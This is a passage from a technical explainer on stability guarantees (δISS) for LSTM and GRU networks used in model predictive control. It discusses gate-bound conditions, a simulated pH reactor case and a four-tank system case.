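| −1 to 1 | 0.881 | 3.19 | 10.9 | 4.6 to 4.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.982 | 27.7 | 412 | 27.4 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.9975 | 202 | 20,600 | 202 |

The ceiling C is tight, since a constant input at the top of the range brings the cell arbitrarily close to it. The true constant does grow, but the bound from the ceilings becomes about 100 times too large, because it combines a cell at its ceiling with the forget gate's maximum slope of 1/4. A gate with value f has slope f(1 − f), and the cell stays near C only when f is near 1, where that slope is almost zero. Replacing 1/4 with f(1 − f) in the calculation removes nearly all the excess here. Bounding the slope over the gate's pre-activation interval would not help on its own, because for all three ranges that interval contains 0, where the slope is 1/4.

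### A stability test on a pH process

For a full LSTM, Terzi and colleagues combine the inequalities for c and h into a two-by-two matrix. If the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, the LSTM is incrementally input-to-state stable (δISS). This means the effect of different starting states fades, after which the distance between two trajectories depends only on how far apart their inputs are. The condition applies to a stated range of inputs and to cell states within C.

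They tested it on a simulated reactor in which a valve controls an alkaline flow to regulate pH. The LSTM had seven neurons and its input was normalised to between −1 and 1. During training, a penalty pushed the network towards meeting the condition. The trained network had F = 0.82, I = 0.51 and G = 0.93, so each cell entry stays within 2.6. The matrix was

```
⎡ 0.819   0.215 ⎤
⎣ 0.502   0.135 ⎦
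```

and its spectral radius was 0.95, so the test succeeded. On separate test data, the network scored 96.5% on a measure of fit where 100% is perfect.

This guarantee is strong enough to be useful. The difference between two starting states shrinks about tenfold every 46 steps, or just under eight minutes, while the plant takes 30 to 40 steps to respond to a change. Terzi and colleagues also use the guarantee to design an observer, which estimates the network's state from measurements, and to prove that the observer's error converges to zero. The guarantee is weaker as a bound on sensitivity, because a disturbance that changes every cell update by a fixed amount can accumulate to about 18 times that amount.

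The result is sensitive to the input range. A forget gate of 0.82 corresponds to a pre-activation of 1.52. If all of this came from the input weights, widening the range by 25% would make the test fail, even with the other ceilings unchanged. In this application the input stays within the range because the controller sets it, and the optimisation enforces the limits. The controller followed a series of pH targets between 6 and 8, with a small lasting error in the estimated pH near 8. The stability proof assumes that the plant behaves exactly like the LSTM, but given this error, the match is only approximate.

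*Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) also bases a controller on a δISS condition for explicit sets of states and inputs.

### Gated recurrent units

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler alternative to the LSTM. It has one state vector x, which it updates by

xₜ = zₜxₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)rₜ,

where the update gate z is a sigmoid and r is a tanh. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1. As Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove, a state that starts between −1 and 1 therefore stays there for any input.

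An input limit is still necessary to guarantee a rate at which the GRU forgets its starting state. Suppose a GRU with one state has z equal to the sigmoid of 4u, and r depends only on the input. The difference between two starting states is then multiplied by z at each step. With u held at 1, the difference halves every 38 steps. At u = 2, halving it takes about 2,070 steps. Without an upper limit on u, the halving time can be arbitrarily long.

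The δISS condition of Bonassi and colleagues reflects this through a term with 1 − Z in its denominator, where Z is the update gate's ceiling for inputs between −1 and 1:

‖U_r‖(‖U_f‖/4 + F) < 1 − ‖U_z‖(1 + R)/(4(1 − Z)).

F is the upper bound on the forget gate, which scales the old state inside r, and R is the upper bound on r. U_r, U_f and U_z are the weights on the old state, and the norm of each is its largest absolute row sum. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) gives a similar derivation for a network with a single gate, again using the fact that the state cannot leave its bounded set.

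Bonassi and colleagues trained two three-layer GRUs to predict two of the water levels in a simulated four-tank system, and enforced the condition on only one of the GRUs. That GRU had an average fit of 97.05% after 640 passes through the training data, while the other had an average fit of 97.21% after 383. The guarantee therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this system, which itself seems to be stable, as they checked with 2,000 random simulations.

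For the network trained without the condition, the left side of the inequality exceeded the right by more than 3,000. But this network also predicted well from random starting states, so it probably failed the test mostly because the condition is loose. With ‖U_z‖ = 5 and R near 1, the denominator 1 − Z alone can produce a value this large if the update gate's pre-activation ceiling is about 7. A known input range therefore makes a stability certificate possible for gated networks, but training usually has to keep the gates' weights small for the certificate to succeed.
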